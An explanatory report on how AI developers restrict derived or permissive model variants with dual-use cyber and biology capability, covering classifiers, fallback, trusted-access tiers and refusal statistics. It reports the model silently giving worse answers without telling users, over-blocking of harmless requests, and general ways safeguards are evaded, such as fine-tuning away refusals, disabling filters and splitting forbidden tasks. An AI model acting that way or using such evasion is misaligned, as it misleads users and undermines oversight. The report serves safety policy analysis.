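# Restricting a fine-tuned model when its base model carries dual-use capability

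## What does it mean to restrict a model derived from a more capable one?

Restricting a derived model means deciding what a particular version may do, and who may use it, in light of what the model it came from can do. AI companies seldom release a large model in only one form. The public may get a version with safeguards while vetted specialists get one with fewer. If the company publishes the model for download, other people may make thousands of altered versions. Some versions will do things that others refuse to do, although all of them come from the same model. These decisions are hardest for dual-use capabilities, which serve both protective and harmful ends, because withholding them also hinders defenders and researchers.

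### How developers make models and hand them out

Current general-purpose models are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a model into stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining gives the network a broad store of information.

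After pretraining, fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, such as radiological images for a model meant to help radiologists. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is also part of this stage. Because fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pretraining, people who can't afford to build a large model can still adapt one. Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can cost even less. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples.

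Bengio and colleagues use "base model" for the raw product of pretraining. The term can also mean any model from which another is derived. This wider sense is more useful for questions of restriction, because the starting point is often a finished product that already has refusal training.

Most people use AI models only as part of a larger system. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Developers can therefore build safeguards into a model's weights, through refusal training for example, or into the surrounding software.

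Access also comes in degrees. With hosted access, a person uses the model through an app or website that the company runs. Through an application programming interface (API), customers can send requests from their own software, and some companies also let customers fine-tune a model this way while the weights stay on the company's machines. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. A company that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, patch it or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

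### Dual use in practice

In computer security, the standard example of a dual-use capability is finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an intruder in. Defenders look for flaws to repair them and attackers to exploit them, but most of the work is the same. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used one of its cybersecurity models to study V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They found two previously unknown flaws and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. An attacker who found the same flaws could have begun an attack by chaining them together to escape one of V8's protective barriers.

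Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how well several models could predict whether genetic changes would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell. These viruses carry gene therapies into the body, and designing them well requires such predictions, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test used unpublished therapeutic candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's strongest models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls well short of showing that a model can design a pathogen. But it does show that a dual-use capability can emerge without being a training goal, which makes it hard for developers to keep such capabilities out of a model simply by not teaching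 them.

### Absent, suppressed or blocked

When a model fails to deliver something harmful, the capability may be in any of three states.

The dual-use capability may be absent from the model's weights, perhaps because the developer removed the relevant material from the training data. In that case, no prompt will bring it out, and someone would have to train it in. The *Singapore Consensus* reports an experiment in which researchers filtered text related to biological hazards out of a model's pretraining data. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to acquiring those capabilities through later fine-tuning as models with protections added after pretraining. Absence therefore makes a capability harder to obtain, but a determined person with the right data might still train it in.

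A suppressed capability is present in the weights, but refusal training keeps the model from using it on request. The suppression exists only in the values of the weights, which further training can change. Bengio and colleagues note that people who hold the weights can undo the suppression.

In the remaining case, the model itself would answer, but something outside it intervenes. This is usually a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as risky. If the operator switches the classifier off, the capability is immediately available without further training. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave such filters out, which is why the *Singapore Consensus* calls them "trivially disabled" for such models.

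Suppression and blocking often occur together, and then it takes an experiment to find out which is doing the work. OpenAI published one in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, normally runs behind safeguards that screen requests about cybersecurity. Approved defenders can use it with those outer safeguards removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a further model, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks. OpenAI gave all three set-ups a collection of advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication or gaining higher privileges on a system, and counted how often each one complied:

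| Set-up | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with outer safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without outer safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Taking the outer safeguards away made almost no difference. On these requests nearly all of the refusing came from the weights, and anyone who had credited the filter would have been wrong. (The requests were at the extreme end; for everyday defensive work, OpenAI says, the outer safeguards do get in the way.)

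The jump to 95% is harder to interpret. The test measures whether a model responds to a request, and GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra training in skills as well as compliance, so the figure alone cannot show that Sol already had the ability. OpenAI's other tests are better evidence that it did. On ExploitBench, where a model must develop a known flaw in V8 into a full exploit, Sol without its outer safeguards did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard length of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with more turns. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on a different exploit benchmark and on finding new flaws. Still, Sol had a large suppressed capability, since it refused 98 of every 100 advanced requests but could do difficult exploit work on benchmarks.

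### Why a refusal reveals so little

A security engineer who has just installed a patch for a published flaw may want demonstration code that exploits the flaw, to check that the patch works. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a request like this to illustrate its levels of access. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 may see a notice that the system has flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, or the model may decline and offer something safer, such as a tool that checks which version of the software is installed. A verified defender who sends the same request to GPT-5.5 gets the code.

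Now suppose the engineer tries a small model that never learned to write such code. It may well decline in much the same words, because refusal training works on the topic of a request, regardless of whether the model could fulfill it. In every case, the engineer sees no sign of the capability. A notice from the system is some evidence of an outer block, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without one. A plain refusal in the model's own voice fits a suppressed capability and an absent one equally well.

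Fallback, the practice of passing a blocked request to a less capable model, also makes a restricted model harder to assess, because the user gets a real answer from a different model. Anthropic tells users when this happens, but a tester who ignored the notice would be measuring the substitute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which records the company's safety tests, gives an example. The two models have the same weights, but on cybersecurity tasks Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8, which receives its blocked requests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills such as exploit development.

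### One model in two configurations

Fable 5 is a guarded version of a powerful model, released with safeguards that block part of what the model can do. Anthropic launched it for general use on June 9, 2026, and gave Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic calls the two "configurations" of one model and says in a footnote to its announcement that the safeguards distinguish them and are why they have different names. According to early data, Fable 5's safeguards sent nothing to a weaker model in more than 95% of sessions, and in those sessions it performed effectively the same as Mythos 5.

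Fable 5 is a different product made from the same weights, so it is not a derived model if deriving a model means changing weights or training new ones. The block restricts the dangerous capability but removes none of it. Safeguards for different fields can also be switched off separately. Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would switch off the biology and chemistry safeguards and leave the cybersecurity ones on, creating a third configuration of the same model.

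Later releases kept this design. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again describes two configurations of one model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says many flagged queries about cybersecurity and biology still go to less capable models.

### A permissive variant of a public model

OpenAI restricted access to a fine-tuned model whose base model was already public. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4, in April 2026. The variant has a lower "refusal boundary" for legitimate security work and adds abilities such as analysing compiled software without its source code. OpenAI initially offered it only to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers.

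Anthropic and OpenAI both give more help to customers who have proved who they are, but their technical methods differ. Anthropic can turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5 by lifting safeguards. OpenAI had to train GPT-5.4-Cyber, so it now has a second set of weights to protect, with fewer refusals built in. OpenAI also uses the simpler method of lifting safeguards, for example when it gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer ones.

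Permissive variants differ in how much capability they add to their base models. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber, the successor from May 2026, was mainly trained to be more permissive and was not meant to add much capability. If so, nearly everything it could do was already present but suppressed in the public model's weights. GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained to be both more permissive and more capable. By late November 2026, OpenAI was retiring GPT-5.5-Cyber and offering GPT-5.6-Cyber and a newer GPT-6 Cyber only to approved organisations.

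### An outsider's fine-tune

People can download an open-weight model, train it further on data of their choosing, and use or publish the result without asking anyone. Much of this work is ordinary and useful. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

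Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training. A hobbyist could therefore unlock a suppressed capability without intending to or noticing. The original developer can publish a corrected model afterwards but cannot make anyone switch to it.

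### Behaviour, capability or user

What, then, should restrictions follow: the behaviour of the derived model, the capability of its base model, or the identity of the user?

One option is to judge each version by what it does in use. By that standard, Fable 5 would be roughly equivalent to Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity and fit for the public, while GPT-5.4-Cyber would need tighter control than GPT-5.4. This approach is appealing because a capability can't cause harm if nobody can use it. But it relies entirely on the safeguards, because anyone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity effectively has access to Mythos 5's capability in that area.

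NIST, the US standards agency, instead defines dual-use foundation models by capability. A model counts if it could, for example, substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons. The definition covers such models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards", so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 belong in the same class. The definition only classifies models, and it would make a blunt rule for access. Applied strictly, such a rule would deny the public Fable 5 even though the great majority of sessions never touch a sensitive subject. It would also give little reason to treat GPT-5.5-Cyber differently from GPT-5.5, even though one will carry out requests the other refuses.

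OpenAI argues for looking at the user, writing in April 2026 that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on who is asking, what evidence of trust there is and how much access they have. That explains why the engineer with the patch should get the demonstration code and an anonymous stranger should not. But this approach requires someone who can check users, and no one checks the users of a downloaded model.

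For open weights, the developer must therefore decide on restrictions before release and account for what others will do to the model. The *Singapore Consensus* says that a worst-case assessment must consider the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. This comes close to judging the model by its base model's capability, plus any capability an outsider could easily add through training. The case for judging a hosted model by its behaviour is much stronger, provided the safeguards hold and the company can detect when they fail.

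## How do safeguards block a capability that the model still has?

Fable 5 can find and exploit software flaws as well as Mythos 5 can, but Anthropic uses several layers of safeguards to keep the public from using that ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth". Each safeguard is imperfect, but together they make the model much harder to misuse.

### One request, step by step

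Suppose that the security engineer with the newly installed patch asks Fable 5 for the demonstration code.

Refusal training, the innermost safeguard, probably does little here. Any reluctance that Anthropic trained into Fable 5 would also appear in Mythos 5, whose users are vetted defenders who need such code. In the system card for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models but still helped with dual-use security tasks. OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose weights produced nearly all the refusals of advanced requests.

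Refusal training matters more when a request has no legitimate purpose. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the outer safeguards off, on harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them. The other responses, about one in 19, gave some help towards the harm, by a deliberately strict standard. Often the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. The rate of harmless responses rose to 99.53% on claude.ai, where Anthropic places standing safety instructions before each conversation. The model almost never refused harmless questions on sensitive subjects, with a refusal rate of 0% without those instructions and 0.34% with them. Refusal training is less reliable in long conversations, where Anthropic's reviewers sometimes saw the model relax a limit it had already set.

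Safety classifiers are the main safeguard that applies to the engineer's request. Fable 5.1 screens for cybersecurity in two stages. First, a probe checks all traffic by reading the activity inside the model as it processes text. Anything that looks related to cybersecurity then goes to a second AI model, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. Presumably this saves computing power, since the larger classifier processes only part of the traffic. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, variations that mimic jailbreaks, and attacks that other AI systems generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out over many steps, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

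Classifiers can examine the model's output as well as the request, so they may still block the answer to an innocently worded question. But they make mistakes, and users can trick them with unusual prompts. They can also miss a harmful project whose parts each look harmless. Outside testers of Fable 5.1 got some help with a forbidden task by splitting it into requests that Anthropic's rules allow.

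The safeguards block exploit code, so Fable 5 doesn't answer the engineer's request. According to the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic's web, desktop and phone apps automatically pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user which model answered. Software that connects through the main API receives a refusal by default, with a category of reason, but the developer can arrange for another model to take over.

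When the classifiers flag a request, fallback limits the harm to what an answer from the weaker model, Opus 4.8, could cause. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. In September, Anthropic made the narrower claim that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no uplift over Opus 4.8, based on how consistently the classifiers fired in its cybersecurity tests. But Opus 4.8 is also a capable model, so its answers aren't necessarily harmless. Fallback also does nothing about requests that the classifiers miss.

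At launch, Fable 5 gave worse answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling users. Critics objected that this could distort research and benchmark results. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned." Anthropic quickly made the fallback visible, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts. A visible fallback also helps attackers by showing them which attempts failed, so Anthropic gives the simulated attacker in its own tests the same feedback.

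The last safeguard is to review traffic after the model has answered. Anthropic requires all traffic on models of this class to be kept for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. These records help its staff find new jailbreaks, harmless requests that the classifiers blocked, and attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier may miss when each request looks harmless. Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at this data, deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases, and won't train models on it. The review can lead to a better classifier, but it comes too late to stop someone who has already used an answer.

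Some businesses don't want an AI company to retain their data. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic was introducing business safeguards that it described as equivalent to keeping no data but that would still let it police malicious use.

### What the classifiers cover

Fable 5's new classifiers cover four fields. In cybersecurity, they screen for exploit writing and other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance or moving from one compromised machine to the next.

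The broadest safeguards covered biology and chemistry. Earlier Claude models had classifiers for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that these were enough, partly because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and models had become better at real scientific work. At launch, Fable 5 therefore passed most requests in these fields to Opus 4.8.

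The remaining two fields concern the spread of AI capabilities. One classifier screens for large-scale distillation, because someone who trained a rival model on Fable 5's answers could release similar abilities without the safeguards. Another covers the development of advanced language models, including large-scale training systems and AI chip design, because Anthropic worries about speeding up developers whose safeguards may be weaker.

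The classifiers' low trigger rate at launch, under 5% of sessions, can be misleading. A session may contain many requests, so this rate isn't the share of requests blocked. It is also an average over all users, and a virologist will trigger the classifiers much more often than a programmer building a website. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

Outsiders soon found harmless requests that triggered the safeguards. Understanding AI gave the example "What is protein?" and judged the filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model". *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the safeguards also triggered. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks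 it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted responses on about 15% of the tasks, far more often than in Anthropic's average session.

Anthropic doesn't try to block everything to do with cybersecurity. Instead, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

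| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
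| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying how existing malware works | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

The prohibited category includes some work that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an intruder could evade antivirus software. Anthropic still blocks these tasks because they help attackers much more than they help defenders and have a high potential for harm.

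Whether flaw finding counts as high-risk or low-risk depends on what other models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a kind of flaw, Anthropic wants to block the search. Once many widely available models can find it, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it. The same request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk without any change in Fable 5.

### Why the wording of a request isn't enough

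A penetration tester hired by a bank to break into its network and a thief trying to break into the same network could send Fable 5 the same request and use the same answer. Anthropic says that for high-risk dual use, legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and whether they have authorisation. The technical content of the request does not include either fact.

In biology, someone who asks how to grow a virus or purify a toxin may be working on a treatment or a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

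The tester could explain the situation, but the thief could write the same explanation, and the model can't check it. This weakness also matters in practice, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its models.

Better training can help a classifier tell apart requests that visibly differ, such as a pupil's question about cells and a plan to alter a virus, but not identical requests from two senders. The operator has to treat both senders alike or get information from somewhere else. Anthropic does both. It blocks high-risk dual-use requests for everyone on Fable, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for Mythos instead.

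Safeguards can sometimes use a visible feature of the request in place of context. Since September, Fable 5.1 has let anyone look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which users usually receive. Defenders usually have the source code, while attackers are more likely to have only the compiled program. The rule is imperfect because anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

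### The safety margin in numbers

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. The classifiers allow a request only if it looks clearly safe, which makes them less likely to allow a harmful one. Anthropic calls the extra blocked requests the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose Fable 5 receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. With a high threshold, it catches 90% of the harmful requests (900) and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones (4,995). Lowering the threshold raises the share of harmful requests caught to 99% (990), but also raises the share of harmless requests blocked to 5% (49,950).

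| Invented setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold, narrow margin | 100 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Low threshold, wide margin | 10 | 49,950 | 50,940 |

Moving to the low threshold stops another 90 harmful requests and blocks another 44,955 harmless ones, or about 500 for each harmful request stopped. Even at the high threshold, most blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, moving to the low threshold would block about 5,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped.

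Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful request could do and how much a wrongly blocked user loses. Fallback reduces the user's loss. Someone who asks what protein is will get a good answer from Opus 4.8, so Anthropic can set a wider margin than it could if it refused outright. Fallback helps less for a biologist designing a drug, who may be using Fable only because of the difference between the two models.

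A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, so someone who partly bypasses the classifier may get answers only to requests in the margin, which are probably harmless.

The example leaves out repeated attempts, which can give a determined attacker a high chance of success even when the miss rate per request is low. At the low threshold, a harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that blocks a request once will probably block a similar one. A hundred blocked requests from one account should also stand out when someone reviews the retained traffic.

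### Have the safeguards become more accurate?

Since launch, Anthropic has mostly tried to block fewer harmless requests. One early exception was a classifier it added in June, which flagged routine coding work more often.

The biology classifier changed most. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. By August, it had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then used the new rules to produce training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks across its products fell by about 85%.

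People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork benefited most. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which was now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

A cut of this size could mean that the classifier has become more accurate or merely more lenient. In the invented example, going back from the low threshold to the high one reduces total blocks by 88%, but the classifier then misses 100 harmful requests instead of 10. Suppose instead that Anthropic retrains the classifier so that it still catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks only 0.5% of harmless ones. It would then block 5,985 requests in total, also an 88% reduction, and still miss only 10 harmful ones.

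Anthropic says its biology classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. The company checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rates for either version. The detailed rewriting makes a real improvement plausible, but the 85% figure is not enough to establish one.

In September, Axios reported that Fable 5.1 had 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 85% figure probably reflects the August improvement, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Some of the cybersecurity reduction came from a policy change. Anthropic began allowing everyone to search source code for flaws, so blocks would have fallen even if the classifier had not improved.

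Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 for both wrongly blocked work and missed harmful requests. For the first, it sampled cybersecurity traffic from older Claude models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. For the second, Anthropic ran the classifiers on a set of harmful cybersecurity examples, and they caught essentially all of them. Together, these results are much better evidence of a more accurate system than a fall in blocks alone. However, because the classifiers scored almost perfectly on the harmful examples, that test can't show whether they have become weaker on harder cases.

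The number of blocks fell again when Fable 5.2 came out in November, to a little under half of its previous level, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two fields account for nearly all blocks, cybersecurity made up roughly three-quarters of them under Fable 5.1.

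These numbers come from early testing on Anthropic's claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, and exclude customers who connect their own software through the API. They also don't separate harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. That may well be true, since a better classifier can block less without missing more, but the number of blocks isn't evidence for it. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit generation, penetration testing and most biology research, so Opus 4.8 would still answer the engineer with the patch.

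## Why restrict a permissive variant when its base model is already public?

OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programmes, which give verified users capabilities that the companies withhold from the public. If approved, the security engineer with the newly installed patch can get the demonstration code from a stronger model instead of relying on a weaker one.

OpenAI's restricted models are variants of public ones. Anyone could use GPT-5.4 in April 2026, but OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted applicants. If the public model already has most of the ability, it isn't obvious what OpenAI gains by restricting the variant.

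### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals on security tasks, and a few partner organisations got more permissive models. In April the company set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers, with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber at the highest. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to test its abilities and safeguards.

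GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, at first for defenders of critical infrastructure. In OpenAI's example of what the extra tier was for, a verified defender who already had demonstration code asked to try it on a live server. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead. Penetration testers routinely run such tests under contract, but doing so is a crime for almost anyone else. In June, OpenAI also improved the variant's skills. CyberMaterial reports that its success rate at reproducing known vulnerabilities on the CyberGym benchmark rose from 81.8% to 85.6%, and that about 30 partners had access to the update.

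In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work with general-purpose models. Daybreak Red is for riskier work, such as penetration testing, and includes the specialised models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber at the same time, partly because researchers had complained about GPT-5.5-Cyber's persistent refusals. On a test of advanced requests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

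GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released in September, made the arrangement harder. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model at that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation done with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on a test of offensive skills, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

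OpenAI released Astra to the public with strict safeguards and phased in access to its advanced cyber abilities, starting with a small group of testers, to be followed by Daybreak Blue customers. The second step has been slow. In early November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI was extending early tests of Astra to more organisations and individual researchers through Blue. But late that month, according to OpenAI's help pages, Blue customers still got Astra with its standard safeguards, and only Red customers got fewer refusals.

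OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model, to a select group of Red customers in November, and says it beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. Google has a similar programme, Fairwind, which according to Shao offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without the cyber guardrails.

### Anthropic's route from Glasswing

Anthropic began with a restricted model that had no public version. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic didn't plan to release the model generally. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted to give defenders time to find and repair flaws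 before attackers had a comparable model.

In June, Anthropic gave 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the vetted group. Other security professionals could get reduced safeguards through a separate Cyber Verification Program, but only on the Opus and Sonnet models.

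A developer can also offer a model's capabilities without giving users direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt the model directly and try to steer it towards harm. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has far less to misuse. In August, Anthropic therefore let business customers run Claude Security, a tool that scans their own code for flaws, on Mythos 5. It also began working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products. Pogorelec notes that Claude Security now offers Mythos 5.2 even to business customers outside the verification programme.

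In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into one programme with three tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and later models. Until then, Mythos 5.1 had been open only to certain verified US organisations, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR.

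Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic announced a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists alongside those models. The programme matters a good deal to professional researchers because Fable still sends most biology research to a weaker model. Vetted organisations can now get Mythos 5.2 through the verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

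### The terms in late 2026

The cybersecurity programmes now look quite similar:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; standard safeguards on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | GPT-5.6-Cyber and fewer refusals on Astra; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
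| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Glasswing members move here | The fewest blocks, with the strictest checks |

To get Daybreak Blue, an individual must be an adult with a paid plan, prove their identity and log in with a physical security key. For businesses, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a check of the company followed by a review by OpenAI. Red customers must also use single sign-on, which puts staff logins under their employer's control. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex,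 users who sign in through ChatGPT must also turn it on themselves.

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data. According to the PyTorchKR summary, Defense Access users also have until December 15 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, which let software connect without a person signing in. At the lower tiers, Anthropic reduces the blocks but doesn't remove them all, so LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) overstates what at least those users get when it describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters.

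### What the restriction is meant to protect

The simplest argument for restricting a permissive variant is that releasing it publicly would make the public model's refusals pointless. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses nearly all of OpenAI's advanced requests. If anyone could choose GPT-5.6-Cyber from the same menu, a thief would switch to it after Sol refused. OpenAI made a version of this argument in April, when it judged its safeguards sufficient for broad release of its general models but said models trained to be more permissive needed tighter controls.

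A variant may also have skills that the public version lacks. OpenAI said GPT-5.4-Cyber added binary reverse engineering, the analysis of compiled programs. This can help a defender examine a suspicious file or an attacker look for flaws in commercial software. If GPT-5.4 lacks the skill, bypassing its safeguards won't provide it.

It's hard to tell how much of this skill was new, since GPT-5.4's refusals could have hidden it. Any advantage was brief. In May, OpenAI listed binary reverse engineering among the tasks verified defenders could do with ordinary GPT-5.5. Either the new general model had caught up within a month, or much of the improvement had come from fewer refusals.

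Third, a permissive variant would save misusers effort, because they could ask it directly for help with an attack. Getting that help from a guarded model takes skill and time, and success with one request doesn't guarantee success with the next. Failed attempts also leave a record.

### Measuring the gap

All these benefits are limited, because restricting the variant can at most deny a misuser the help they can't already get from the public version. The benefits shrink as the public version's safeguards get weaker.

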